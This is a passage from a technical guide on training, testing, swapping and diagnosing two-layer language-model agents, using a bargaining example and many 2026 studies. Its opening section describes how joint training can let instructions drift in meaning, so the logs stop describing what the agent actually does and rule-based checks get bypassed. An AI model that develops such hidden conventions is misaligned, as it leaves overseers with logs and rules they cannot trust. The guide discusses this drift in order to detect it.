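When both layers learn from the same reward, nothing in that reward requires them to use words in the usual way. Suppose a developer trains the bargaining planner together with its executor. Early in training, the executor sometimes responds to the instruction "ask a question" by naming a low price, and the seller accepts. The reward makes the planner more likely to pick "ask a question" and the executor more likely to respond with a low price. After enough training, "ask a question" could come to mean "make a low offer".

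The agent might still negotiate well, but its log would no longer describe what it does. A rule that forbids price offers in certain states would fail, because it would block only the instruction "propose a counter price". The learned meaning might also be lost if the developer later replaced the executor.

The evidence from the systems above is indirect. In ORCHID, the controller retrained on the first round's successes did better than the original when paired with its own planner. But with subgoal images from expert demonstrations, the retrained controller succeeded on 87.6% of tasks and the original on 90.0%. After three rounds, the controller did slightly better with its own planner's images (92.1%) than with the expert images (91.2%). So training the two together made the controller better suited to its planner and slightly less suited to images from another source. The effect was small,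 and the instructions were images, which, unlike words, have no dictionary meaning to drift from.

In Yang and colleagues' password example, joint training made the instruction more explicit, which is consistent with a reward that counts correct values in the plan. *HiPER* includes sample runs in which the subgoals make sense to a reader, although nobody supervised the wording. But a few runs can't show whether the model uses the same words consistently over thousands of episodes.

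A frozen executor gives some protection against drift, because its response to ordinary language doesn't change. An orchestrator that writes free text could still learn odd phrases that happen to work, much as changing one capital letter could matter in the search for robot instructions. If the executor is also trained, a KL penalty helps by discouraging large changes from its original word probabilities. HiPER uses this penalty, but Yang and colleagues left it out.

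To test for drift, the developer can save copies of both layers before joint training, then pair each trained layer with the other's original version. If the trained layers work well together but badly in these mixed pairs, they may have developed their own conventions. A person can then check whether a sample of the instructions matches the behaviour that followed.

### Testing each action before training

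A fault like the one in action A takes the least work to find before the policy starts learning. The developer can extend the earlier wording test by running each attempt to the end of the task. For each action, the developer can then measure how often the executor follows it, how often it succeeds when followed, and how often it succeeds overall.

With eleven actions and 50 states for each, this takes 550 runs. If the executor follows an action half the time, 50 runs measure that rate to within about 14 percentage points. That is enough to spot a badly followed instruction but not to rank two actions with similar success rates. The developer should start with the actions that do much better when followed than overall, reword the instruction or supply the missing facts, and rerun the test.

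The next step is to train the policy with the executor frozen. The policy should try every action occasionally, even late in training, so that it doesn't stop choosing one because of a few bad early results. When training ends, the developer should rerun the test on the rarely chosen actions. If an instruction needs repair, the developer has to reset the policy's estimate for that action after the repair.

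If the executor still ignores important instructions after the developer has reworded them, it makes sense to train the executor, provided the developer has access to its weights. The training data should cover every action the policy can choose, even those it currently avoids. The developer can then freeze the improved executor and train the policy on new attempts, so that results from the old executor don't affect the policy's estimates. If the two layers still don't work well together, the developer can repeat the cycle or try training them jointly, using the saved copies to check how the meanings of the instructions have changed.

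## Replacing the executor after training

Providers often update and retire language models, so a trained policy will eventually direct an executor it wasn't trained with. The menu and the sentences stay the same, but the new executor may respond to them differently, which changes the value of each action.

Suppose the old executor makes timid offers in response to "propose a counter price". The policy has learned that this action leads to an average deal score of 0.3, while "ask a question" leads to 0.4, so it usually asks. The new executor bargains harder, and a counter-offer is now worth 0.6, but the policy keeps asking questions. The agent still scores 0.4, so the developer gets no sign that it could score 0.6. It is easier to notice when the new executor carries out an action badly that the policy relies on, because scores fall at once.

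Models can differ greatly in how they act on the same text. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) tested dialogue models against six language models that played users with identical personas and instructions. DeepSeek-V3.2 was so strict a user that two dialogue models almost never persuaded it before training. The six models played users rather than executors, but an executor also has to interpret a short description of how to behave. Training improved the dialogue models' results with all six simulated users, so a policy can learn something that works despite such differences.

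### Advice that carried over

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained small language models to read a task and write free-text advice for a frozen executor. The executor answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the advisor according to the answer's score. To save money, they trained with cheap executors and then switched to stronger ones. By their estimate, training one advisor on 200 examples takes 32,000 calls to the executor, which would cost thousands of dollars with a leading model.

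In one task, the executor writes a review of a book or film for a named person. Each of five people secretly prefers a certain length, from 10 to 1,000 words, and the reward depends on how close the review comes:

reward = 1 / (1 + |length − preferred length| / preferred length)

An advisor trained with GPT-4o mini raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average reward from 0.433 to 0.836. If every review missed its target length by the same proportion, that error would have fallen from about 130% to about 20%. The task is easy, since the advisor only has to learn five people's preferences and the executor only has to write to a stated length. Claude had no way to know the preferences without advice, so almost any clear message about them would have helped.

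The other tasks are more demanding. In the translation task, the executor translates sentences from Kalamang, a language with very little text for models to learn from, using translations of matching fragments. The chrF score measures how closely the characters match a reference translation, and a human expert scored 51.6. In the tax task, the executor calculates the tax a person owes from their details and the filing instructions. In the coding task, it fixes bugs in one Python library, and the advisor tries to reduce the number of steps the executor takes.

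| Task | Executor | Alone | With advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (chrF) | GPT-4o mini, used in training | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Taxes (% correct) | GPT-4.1 mini, used in training | 64.8 | 76.8 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Bug fixing (steps, fewer is better) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, used in training | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
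| | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

The advisors helped every new executor, including those from other companies. In translation, the gain shrank as the executor improved, and all three executors ended up within three points of each other. The stronger executors probably already had much of the knowledge the advisor supplied. The tax result is less certain because the test had only 25 cases. The executors fixed about as many bugs with the advisor as without it, so they didn't save steps by giving up early.

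Asawa and colleagues still expect an advisor to help most with the executor it was trained with. The results in *ADVISD* support this, because advisors moved to an executor from another model family scored lower than advisors trained for that executor.

### Guidance that stopped helping

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, obtained much worse results with coding agents. A language model reads an agent's failed attempts and edits the agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the frozen executor. They developed ten harnesses with one small model, then used them unchanged with two other executors, Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2. On 108 software tasks, the average gain over the plain starting harness was close to zero. With DeepSeek, eight of the ten did worse than the starting harness.

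Two of the harnesses show what can and can't carry over. The table gives the percentage of tasks each executor solved.

| Executor | Starting harness | Harness with an editing tool | Harness with fixes for the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, used in development | 28.7 | 32.4 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 13.9 | 21.0 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 28.1 | 29.0 | 28.7 |

Both harnesses raised the small model's score by about four points, so testing on that model alone couldn't have shown which would transfer. With the starting harness, Qwen edited files through shell commands, which often broke because of quotation marks in the code. The editing tool avoids the shell, and Wang and colleagues found that this explained all eight tasks that Qwen newly solved. The other harness corrected habits of the small model that Qwen didn't share.

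Even the editing tool helped only where the executor would otherwise have had to pass edits through shell quoting. On a second set of tasks, the executor never had to do this, and no harness produced a similar improvement.

Studies give mixed results on how well optimised prompts work with a different model. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), prompts raised scores by 3.5 points on average with the model they came from and by 1.3 points with other models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that prompts moved between models improved play in 31 of 49 pairings and worsened it in 16. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving prompts between models lowered accuracy on a language-reasoning test by an average of 1.4 points.

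Heavily shortened instructions may also stop working when the executor is replaced. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes an experiment that shortened the examples in a prompt as far as possible while keeping the prompt usable for each model. Most of the shortened prompts worked with other models, but one made for Qwen-2.5-32B failed with every other model. Similarly, the best phrase found by searching with one executor may work only with that executor.

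### Knowledge of the task or of the executor

The two sets of results are compatible if the advisors mostly learned about the task and the harnesses mostly learned about one model. For example, a person's preferred review length is the same whichever model writes the review, but a reminder to stop repeating a command helps only a model that repeats commands.

The same piece of advice can reflect both what the user wants and a correction for the old executor's habits. Suppose someone wants 600 words and the old executor always writes 20% more than the advisor requests. Requesting 600 produces 720 words and a reward of 0.83, so the advisor learns to request 500, which produces 600. With a new executor that writes exactly the requested length, the same advice produces 500 words and a reward of 0.86, although requesting 600 would earn 1. The new executor still does better with the advice than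 without it, so comparing only those two results would hide the error. Something similar may have happened in the review task, because Asawa and colleagues attribute a drop in reward with GPT-5 to advice tailored to GPT-4o mini.

A policy with a fixed menu can't adjust its wording this way, so it compensates through the actions it chooses, for example by avoiding counter-offers that the old executor made badly.

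Choices transfer best when they depend more on the task state than on the executor. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), the only choice is whether to keep a model's earlier replies in its context or remove them. A simple policy trained on GPT-5.2's outputs also worked for other models, apparently because the right choice depended mainly on the conversation. But in the original setting, two of the new models did best when the program always removed the replies, so they didn't need a policy.

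Choices about particular executors transfer less well. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) compares orchestrators after all their executors were replaced. Conductor's score fell from 44.0 to 40.9, and it lost nearly all of its lead over the best single model. A design that separates the plan from the choice of executor scored 50.2. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), an orchestrator that received descriptions of its replacement executors scored 86.5, ahead of the best single model's 84.9. A policy that chooses among executors therefore needs current information about them.

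When the executor is replaced, parts that were trained together should be moved together. *ExpHarness* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a store of lessons from earlier attempts and a small policy that controls which lessons the executor sees. After a change of executor, moving both usually came closer to full retraining than moving either one alone. A gap remained when the change was from a larger executor to a smaller one. That comparison doesn't include a result for the smaller executor alone, so it doesn't show whether the transferred parts helped. For an agent with a menu, the equivalent is to move the policy and its tested sentences together, then change one at a time.

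Research on driving suggests a way to correct a policy's expectations without retraining all of it. *Plans Are Not Executions* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that predict the result of each candidate path before choosing one. Different controllers follow the same path with different acceleration, steering and delay, so the paper adds a module that compares planned and actual paths from a new controller and adjusts the planner's predictions. Across ten new controllers, the average score rose only from 88.0 to 88.6, but in scenes where the original planner did badly, it rose from 32.0 to 46.1. A similar module without information about the controller reached 35.2 in those scenes.

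In a test with five of the controllers, 64 pairs of planned and actual paths worked as well as 1,024. A bargaining policy could also receive a short profile of its executor, such as the average concession the executor makes when told to counter. The policy would have to train with several executors to learn how to use the profile, as Zhao and colleagues' module did with controllers. Profiling a language model would probably require a larger sample, because a sentence allows many more responses than a path does.

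### What to do when the model changes

The costs below are for the bargaining agent, with its eleven actions and 50 saved states. The developer should keep the simulated seller and the judge on their old versions throughout, so that only the executor changes.

1. **Save the working system.** The developer should store the policy's weights, the instruction sentences, the executor's version and settings, the completion checks and all test results together. Storage costs almost nothing, but a rollback also requires access to the old executor. If the provider is about to withdraw it, the developer should run any missing tests first and prepare another fallback, such as a model with downloadable weights.

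2. **Check the format.** A few dozen calls will show whether the program can read the new executor's replies and tool calls. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested a coding model that solved 52.6% of tasks in the software environment it had trained in. In another environment, it solved 8.4%, because the program couldn't read most of its tool calls. A fault like this needs a format fix, and retraining the policy would be a waste.

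3. **Rerun the wording and adherence tests.** Running the current sentences twice in every state takes 1,100 short replies, a quarter of the original wording test. If the new executor misreads a sentence, testing seven paraphrases takes another 350 replies.

4. **Compare results action by action.** From each saved state, the program forces each action once and lets the policy finish the negotiation, which takes 550 runs. If the old executor's results aren't on file, it takes 1,100. With 50 runs per action on each executor, the margin of error on a difference in success rates can be about 20 percentage points, so this step finds only large changes. The developer should spend extra runs on the actions the policy uses most and on any that now seem better. Repeats matter here, because half of the changes in task outcomes that Wang and colleagues rechecked during development disappeared on a second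 run.

5. **Test the new executor with and without the policy.** Two sets of 200 complete negotiations can reveal a difference of roughly ten points in success rate. A stronger executor may no longer need the policy.

The results then point to one of five decisions.

| Finding | Decision | Further cost |
|---|---|---|
| Actions have similar effects and the same ones come out best | Keep the policy | None |
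| The executor misreads a few sentences | Reword those actions and retest them | 350 replies and 50 full runs per action |
| The executor follows the sentences, but different actions now come out best | Fine-tune the policy | Perhaps 250 conversations to start with |
| Many actions have changed, or fine-tuning stops helping | Retrain the policy, and revise the menu if necessary | About 1,000 conversations |
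| The executor does as well alone | Remove the policy | None |

Sometimes a smaller adjustment is enough. *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* (2026) replaced the executor, kept the trained navigator unchanged, and retuned one setting on 200 training games. For a bargaining agent, the setting to retune could be how confident the policy must be before it sends an instruction.

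Fine-tuning should use only conversations with the new executor, and the program should make the policy try the actions it had learned to avoid. The 250 conversations are a guess, equal to a quarter of the original training run, so the developer should continue while scores are still rising. Full retraining can reuse PPDPP's imitation stage, because that stage trained the policy on human dialogues without an executor.

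The evidence for adapting an old harness instead of developing a new one is weak. Wang and colleagues gave their transferred harnesses two more rounds of development with each new executor. With DeepSeek, one harness's score rose from 24.7% to 31.2%, while another's fell from 26.9% to 22.8%. The best adapted harness beat the best one developed from scratch, but there were ten adapted harnesses and only two new ones. The original development also took substantial time and computation. With a 27-billion-parameter executor, each six-round run took 1,035 to 1,467 task attempts and 15 to 47 hours.

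Once the new version passes its tests, the developer can give it a tenth of real conversations and set the conditions for a rollback in advance, such as a five-point drop in deals closed. The new version will have handled 500 conversations after about 5,000 in total, and both versions have to stay in service until then. A rollback should restore the whole saved system, because the old policy may work badly with sentences rewritten for the new executor.

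A provider can also change a model without changing its name. A daily check for this, running each action in five saved states, takes only 55 replies. A sudden shift in the average offer would be a reason to repeat the full tests.

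## Finding out which layer caused a failure

A success rate reflects everything from the policy's choice to the result, so very different faults can produce the same rate. In a task with one choice, where a bad choice always fails, an agent succeeds 48% of the time if its policy chooses well 50% of the time and its executor carries out 96% of the good choices. An agent with those two rates swapped also succeeds 48% of the time. Retraining the policy would help the first agent a lot and the second hardly at all.

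It is even harder to tell which layer failed when the score is zero. *PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two VLA robot policies on household tasks such as running a dishwasher. The robots completed none of the 120 test episodes, with or without a planner above them. Even with perfect plans, more than 90% of failed attempts stopped at moving to a place, picking something up or operating a door. When the simulator carried out every step perfectly, the best planner still completed an average of only 57.3% of its plan. Both layers were at fault, and repairing only one would have left most tasks unfinished.

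Testing each layer on its own tasks isn't enough either; the layers also need testing while they work together. *Mind2Act World*, a robot benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), has tasks that mainly require reasoning, tasks that mainly require precise movement, and tasks that require both. The strongest agent succeeded in 52.7% of the reasoning episodes and 39.0% of the movement episodes. If the two abilities failed independently, it would succeed in about 21% of the combined episodes, but it succeeded in 12.0%. The comparison is rough because the combined tasks differ in other ways.

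### Replacing one layer at a time

Reference substitution replaces one layer with a known good one, keeps the rest of the agent unchanged and measures how much performance recovers. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes an early version for systems made of several machine-learning components. People corrected the output of chosen components, and evaluators judged the whole system's output before and after the corrections. The method needs components with clearly defined inputs and outputs that people can read. A menu of actions, each with its own sentence, meets both requirements.

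For the bargaining agent, the reference policy could be a skilled negotiator who reads the same dialogue and picks from the same eleven actions. The reference executor could be a person who sees the chosen action and all the facts, then writes the buyer's message. The simulated seller and the judge stay the same. Suppose the four pairings reach a good deal this often:

| | Language-model executor | Reference executor |
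|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 48% | 82% |
| Reference policy | 55% | 95% |

Replacing the policy adds 7 points with the original executor and 13 with the reference executor. Replacing the executor adds 34 points with the learned policy and 40 with the reference policy. Whichever layer the developer replaces first, replacing the executor closes most of the 47-point gap.

The two single replacements add up to 41 points, which is 6 short of the full gap. Some negotiations succeed only if both layers change, for example when the policy counters at the wrong moment and the executor also leaves out the price. The sum can also come out too high, because a failure that either replacement would fix gets counted twice. If no replacement ever turns a success into a failure, the difference is:

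95 − 55 − 82 + 48 = (share that needs both repairs) − (share that either repair would fix) = 6%

So at least 6% of these negotiations need both repairs. A developer who wants one figure per layer can average each layer's two comparisons, which gives 37 points for the executor and 10 for the policy. The figures of 34 and 7 are more useful for deciding what to repair next, because they measure the effect of each repair on the agent as it is now.

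The remaining 5% fail even with both references. Perhaps those sellers would never accept a good price, or the menu lacks an action the negotiator needs.

### A planner with bad subgoals

In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) used reference substitution on a system that pushes a block into place in simulation. They kept a trained controller frozen and added an upper layer that gives it intermediate targets. Neither layer is a language model, and the targets are internal codes for camera images, so the study covers how to locate a fault but doesn't address how instructions are worded.

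On problems where the goal was 50 steps away, the controller alone succeeded 52.7% of the time. With the new upper layer, it succeeded 38.7% of the time, or 42.0% when the upper layer kept to one plan instead of replanning. Caselli and colleagues then replaced the generated subgoals with true ones from recorded demonstrations, and success rose to 73.3%. The controller could evidently follow good subgoals, so the main fault was in the upper layer.

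They then looked for the faulty part of that layer. The layer has a model that predicts where a series of movements will lead and a search that picks the series with the best predicted outcome. The table gives the prediction error for two successive subgoals.

| Source of the movements | First subgoal | Second subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded demonstrations | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| The search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

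The model predicted ordinary movements fairly well. The search, however, had found unusual movements that seemed to end almost exactly at the goal but gave the controller a poor first target.

Based on this diagnosis, Caselli and colleagues kept the search close to movements from the training data. Success rose from 38.7% to 48.7% with replanning and from 42.0% to 64.0% with a single plan. These figures are averages over three runs of 50 episodes, using the best settings they found for each version. An improvement this large is stronger evidence for the diagnosis than the substitution alone, because the change tests the suspected cause directly.

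### Swapping controllers in a network defence

Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, put different controllers into the same two-layer system. Every five steps, a planner picks the part of a simulated computer network to defend. At each step, an executor isolates a computer, places a decoy or does nothing. Each layer can be either a frozen language model or a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the observations, actions and attacker stay the same when the controllers change.

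The table shows results with Llama-3.3-70B as the language model. "Spread" is the percentage of steps on which the attacker moved to another computer, and "damage" is the percentage on which it carried out its final attack, so lower is better for both.

| Planner | Executor | Small network: damage | Large network: spread | Large network: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 1.22 | 17.95 | 15.20 |
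| Language model | Trained | 16.45 | 11.75 | 9.25 |
| Language model | Language model | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On the large network, changing the planner helped somewhat, and then changing the executor as well nearly stopped the attacker. Three language models with 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters scored identically as planners directing the trained executor. They may all have made the same choices, or the executor may have acted much the same whatever they chose. A log of the planners' choices would make it possible to tell which happened.

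The small network shows why a developer shouldn't judge a layer by testing it with only one partner. Damage rose from 1.22% to 16.45% when the language-model planner directed the trained executor, but was only 0.10% when the same planner directed a language-model executor. The trained executor may have depended on patterns in the trained planner's behavior that the language model didn't share.

Doppalapudi and colleagues didn't run the fourth pairing, a trained planner above a language-model executor, which is closest to the bargaining agent. Without it, the results can't show whether the language-model planner contributed anything once the executor was good. Each result also comes from only 20 episodes with one random seed.

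In other systems, the planner is the weaker layer. In *PEAR* (2025), which pairs language models as planners and executors for tool-using tasks, the planner mattered more than the executor. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner, performance stayed at about 30% with either of two executors. A developer therefore has to measure both layers in each new agent.

### Separating the message from the executor's skill

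In the bargaining table, the reference executor's 34-point gain combines the effects of everything below the policy, namely the wording, the context and the language model's ability to act on them. The next substitution keeps the language model and changes only its input. A person writes a clear instruction for the policy's chosen action at that moment and adds every relevant fact.

Suppose success rises from 48% to 76%. Then 28 of the 34 points come from the message, so the developer should fix the sentences and the context before looking for a better executor. The last 6 points probably reflect the language model's skill, although the person may also have left something out. If success had risen only to 52%, rewording would be a poor use of time.

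The person writing the instruction must not improve the policy's decision. If the policy picks "propose a counter price" and the person writes "Offer 170 dollars", the person has chosen the price. If that sentence improves the result, the action may leave too much open, in which case the menu of actions should change. The person should therefore write one version that restates only the chosen action, and can write another that adds the missing decision.

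The developer can also separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the context by running the old sentence with the full context and the new sentence with the old context.

### Changing only the message

Four small changes help find what is wrong with a message. The developer makes each change in the same saved states and compares the executor's replies with its usual ones.

| Change | If the behaviour changes | If it stays the same |
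|---|---|---|
| Remove the instruction | The executor was using it | The rest of the prompt already determines the reply |
| Swap in another action's instruction | If the reply fits the new action, the instruction controls the choice | The executor ignores the instruction or treats both sentences alike |
| Paraphrase the instruction | The action depends on its wording | These wordings don't explain the failure |
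| Restore omitted state | The executor lacked a fact it could use | The fact wasn't needed, or the executor can't use it |

A test's result can depend on which states it uses. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) swapped the instructions given to a vision-language-action model while keeping the starting scene fixed. On one set of tasks, where the layout of objects gives away the usual task, the robot did the usual task in 97% to 100% of episodes and the instructed one in at most 1%. It did the usual task equally well when the instruction was gibberish. If the test had used only the normal instructions, the robot would have appeared to follow them.

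On another set of tasks, all in one scene, the robot completed the instructed task 97% of the time. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) tested a different robot policy on the same set without the instruction, and success fell from 96.8% to 8.8%. For a bargaining agent, useful test states are those where several moves make sense. If the seller has just asked "What's your best offer?", the buyer will probably name a price whatever the instruction is.

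*Plans Fade Fast* (2026) points out that removing a long plan also shortens the prompt and changes the position of the later text. It recommends controls such as filler of the same length and the same plan with its steps shuffled. In the coding-agent study, Liu and colleagues also removed single phases and changed the order of the phases. These tests can show which part of a plan matters.

Tests of paraphrased instructions also need to control for the difficulty of the physical task. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) kept the target object in the same position while changing the instruction, so that a failure caused by a harder reach wouldn't be blamed on the wording. The robot policy π0.5 was still sensitive to paraphrasing and to instructions with too little or too much detail.

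A failed attempt to restore state is easy to misread, because the model may be unable to use the information it was given. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) tested models that watch a scene and choose skills, which the simulator then carries out using its own knowledge of the scene. On the affected tasks, they showed the models more video frames or corrected the prompt. GPT-6 Astra's overall success rose from 77.8% to 92.3%, but GPT-4o's rose only from 30.8% to 31.9%. A developer who tested only GPT-4o might have concluded that the original input was complete. It is worth repeating the test with a stronger model before ruling out missing information.

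### Separating wording from chance

An executor can respond differently to the same sentence on two attempts, so a bad result after a paraphrase may not be due to the paraphrase. Running each wording several times from the same saved state separates the effect of the wording from this variation.

Suppose the developer tests four wordings of "propose a counter price" 50 times each. A reply scores 1 if it names a price and 0 if it doesn't, so the seller's answer can't affect the result. The wordings succeed 90%, 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, an average of 60%. The developer can then split the variance of the scores into two parts by wording, where the test of an action's size split it by reply.

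The part due to wording is the average squared distance of the four rates from 0.60:

(0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.40²) / 4 = 0.075

The part due to the executor's own randomness is the average of p(1 − p) for the four rates:

(0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.16) / 4 = 0.165

The total variance is 0.24, so wording accounts for about 31% of it. Using the best wording every time would still raise the success rate from 60% to about 90%, so the developer should look at the separate rates as well as the shares.

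If all four wordings had succeeded 60% of the time, the wording part would be zero, and choosing among them would not raise the success rate. The developer could instead lower the executor's sampling temperature, or have the program check each reply for a price and ask again if the price is missing.

Small samples exaggerate the effect of wording. With five runs per wording instead of 50, chance would raise the part due to wording from 0.075 to about 0.10 on average. With only one run per wording, the effect of wording can't be separated from variation between runs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that 10% to 34% of the variance in creative tasks came from differences between a model's answers to the same prompt.

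A test over many states needs a third part for state difficulty, because some states are harder than others. *Brittlebench* (2026) derives a three-part split for benchmark questions, into question difficulty, wording and run-to-run variation. Its reported results use only two parts, so the figure for wording is an upper bound that may include some of the model's randomness. A test of the bargaining agent should run every wording in every state. Otherwise, a sentence tested mostly on talkative sellers may look better than it is.

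### Poor, impossible and ignored actions

Repeated tests take a lot of resources, so developers also use the log to classify failures by cause. For example, Srivastava and colleagues distinguish cases where the orchestrator never obtained a fact, cases where it didn't pass the fact on, and cases where the subagent received the fact but used it wrongly. *LADDER* assigns each lost subgoal the first cause that applies from a list of twelve.

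Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *META-TTL*, developed a checklist for this by automatic search. Their system has a language model that attempts a task several times and another that rewrites its instructions after each attempt. The search repeatedly revised the prompt for the model that writes the instructions and kept versions that led to better later attempts. The version for text adventure games includes a step that sorts earlier advice by what the acting model did with it:

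- If the model followed the advice in the right situation and it failed, the idea itself was probably poor.
- Advice that the model ignored "remains untested", so it counts neither for nor against the idea.
- A failure in the wrong situation may mean that the advice needs a clearer cue for when to use it.
- When a required item or earlier step was missing, the advice was impossible to follow at that point.

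In one game, the instructions suggested casting a spell on a set of scales. The acting model tried this and the game rejected the command, so the next instructions dropped the idea without suggesting another way to phrase the command. In an airline customer-service task, the acting model asked a customer to confirm a change the customer had already approved, and the conversation ended before the model made the change. The earlier instructions hadn't covered this case, so the instruction-writing model added a rule. The next two attempts succeeded.

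With the final prompt, the system scored 0.396 out of a maximum of 1 on the games used in the search, compared with 0.215 for the same models with an unoptimised prompt. On three new games, it scored 0.414, compared with 0.286. Lou and colleagues didn't test the sorting step alone, so its share of the gain is unknown.

The same categories would work for a trained policy's log. If "ask about the bicycle's history" fails mostly because the executor ignores it, the developer should repair the instruction. If it fails mostly because the seller has already ended the conversation, the program should remove it from the menu once the conversation is over. The policy still has to learn from the overall results, as it did with action A in the training example, but the developer can use the number of failures in each category to decide what to repair.

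### When a better layer makes the agent look worse

A policy trained with a faulty executor may have learned to compensate for the fault, like the advisor that requested 500 words to get 600. Switching to a reference executor without the fault could then lower the success rate, say from 48% to 40%, and the developer might conclude that the original executor was better.

Grislain and colleagues call this kind of problem a coupling mismatch when it occurs between separately trained layers. Retraining doesn't always remove it. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found that improving one machine-learning model could make models that use its output perform worse, even after those models were retrained.

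The developer can compare both executors under the reference policy, which has not adapted to either. If the reference executor does better than the original with the reference policy but worse with the learned policy, the learned policy has probably adapted to the original executor's fault. The developer can also retrain a copy of the policy with the reference executor before comparing the two executors. This is practical when the reference executor is a stronger language model, but not when it is a person, who can't write replies for a thousand training conversations.

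The reference itself can be flawed. In *From Grasps to Dexterity* (2026), a robot sometimes did better with subgoals from its learned upper layer than with true subgoals taken from demonstrations. The true subgoals came in a fixed order, so they stopped being useful if the robot knocked the object out of place. A reference policy should therefore choose again after each result, as a human negotiator would.

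### How many runs to make

With 50 negotiations for each pairing in the bargaining table, the 95% margin of error is about 17 points either way for the 34-point executor gain and about 18 for the 28-point gain from a better message. Both gains exceed their margins of error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, and 50 negotiations are few enough for a person to take part in.

The same sample can't measure the smaller differences. The policy's 7-point gain has a margin of error of nearly 20 points, and the 6-point gap between the separate gains and the total has one of about 23. Detecting the 7-point gain with 80% probability would take about 800 negotiations per pairing, which is realistic only with a language model as the reference.

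Starting every pairing from the same saved states can reduce the number of episodes needed, because an easy or stubborn seller then affects both sides of the comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends comparing two models by analysing the difference on each question. Jedlicki and colleagues did this for the extra video frames. Across 250 paired episodes, GPT-6 Astra gained 83 successes and lost 3, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

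## Structured or learned messages in place of free text

When tests show that the instruction caused a failure, the easiest fix is to reword it. Some faults return however carefully the developer words the instruction, and then it may help to send a structured or learned message instead of free text.

Free text is still a strong default. Any language model can read it, so a developer can replace the executor without building a translator, and people can follow the log. Text can also describe an action that nobody listed in advance, such as asking whether the bicycle's frame has ever been welded. A policy that chooses from a fixed menu can't write such an instruction itself, but its developer can add one to the menu by writing a sentence.

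A free-text instruction can leave out the most important decision, and the executor can ignore what it does include. An executor told "Do not go above 150 dollars" can still offer 170. Sentences also describe positions and quantities poorly, which is why pixel points helped a robot that had never learned the word "screw". Some movements are very hard to describe in words. The robotics paper *From LLMs to Actions* (2024) gives the example of step-by-step instructions for a dance.

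### Formal plans for web agents

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a notation for plans that programs can read. Each action has a name, parameters, preconditions that must hold before it starts, and effects that hold afterwards. For the bargaining agent, "propose a counter price" could have the preconditions that the seller has named a price and that no deal exists yet. Its effect would be that the buyer has named a price.

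*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compared PDDL-style plans with plain-text plans for 104 tasks on live websites. A prompted language model, GPT-5 nano, wrote the plans, carried them out and judged the results. The reference plans came from steps that human experts had marked as essential. The table gives percentages, and its first four rows together account for all the human steps.

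| | Plain text | PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps with an exact match | 60.6 | 67.7 |
| Human steps split into several | 29.5 | 22.7 |
| Human steps only partly covered | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| Human steps missing | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Generated steps with no human counterpart | 29.4 | 15.4 |

The PDDL plans were also shorter, averaging 4.4 steps compared with 5.5 for plain text and 3.0 for people. PDDL led in exact matches by 12 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 but by only 3 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

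Plain-text plans often specified too much. One eight-step plan for finding a men's winter coat assumed that the shop had a clearance filter and ended with instructions to loosen the filters and repeat two earlier steps if there were no results.

Plain-text and PDDL plans could also both specify too little. One human plan called for Audis made between 1992 and 2015. The plain-text plan filtered for model years before 2015, and the PDDL plan used `(filter_by_year "before 2015")`. Both left out the 1992 limit, and formal notation can't restore a requirement that the planner omitted.

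When executed, the PDDL plans did almost as well as the human ones, and the plain-text plans did worse. But even with human plans, the executor completed every step in only 38.5% of cases and succeeded at 36.4% of tasks. In one example, the PDDL plan correctly included selecting a theme park called Great Escape, but the executor failed three times to pick it from the site's menu, an error that no plan format would have fixed.

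The study doesn't test PDDL's main advantage, which is that a program can check a plan before the executor starts. The language model wrote the preconditions after the plan and was told to make them fit it, so they were unlikely to expose a bad plan. The gain probably came mostly from shorter, simpler steps. The judge also saw the written effects of each PDDL step when deciding whether the step was complete, which makes the comparison slightly uneven.

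A fixed menu makes it practical to check actions in code. The developer writes the preconditions once for each of the eleven actions, and the code blocks any action whose preconditions don't hold. This would stop the policy from making a counter-offer after the seller has accepted. The check works only for facts that a program can track, so it can't cover a precondition such as "the patient feels understood".

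When agents revised their plans after a failure, the share of the human plans' steps that were missing from the PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Some of those steps may already have been complete, because a model that kept its old plan was prompted to list only the remaining steps. Task success rose after replanning in both formats even though the plans matched human ones less closely, so similarity to a human plan is a weak measure of a plan's usefulness.

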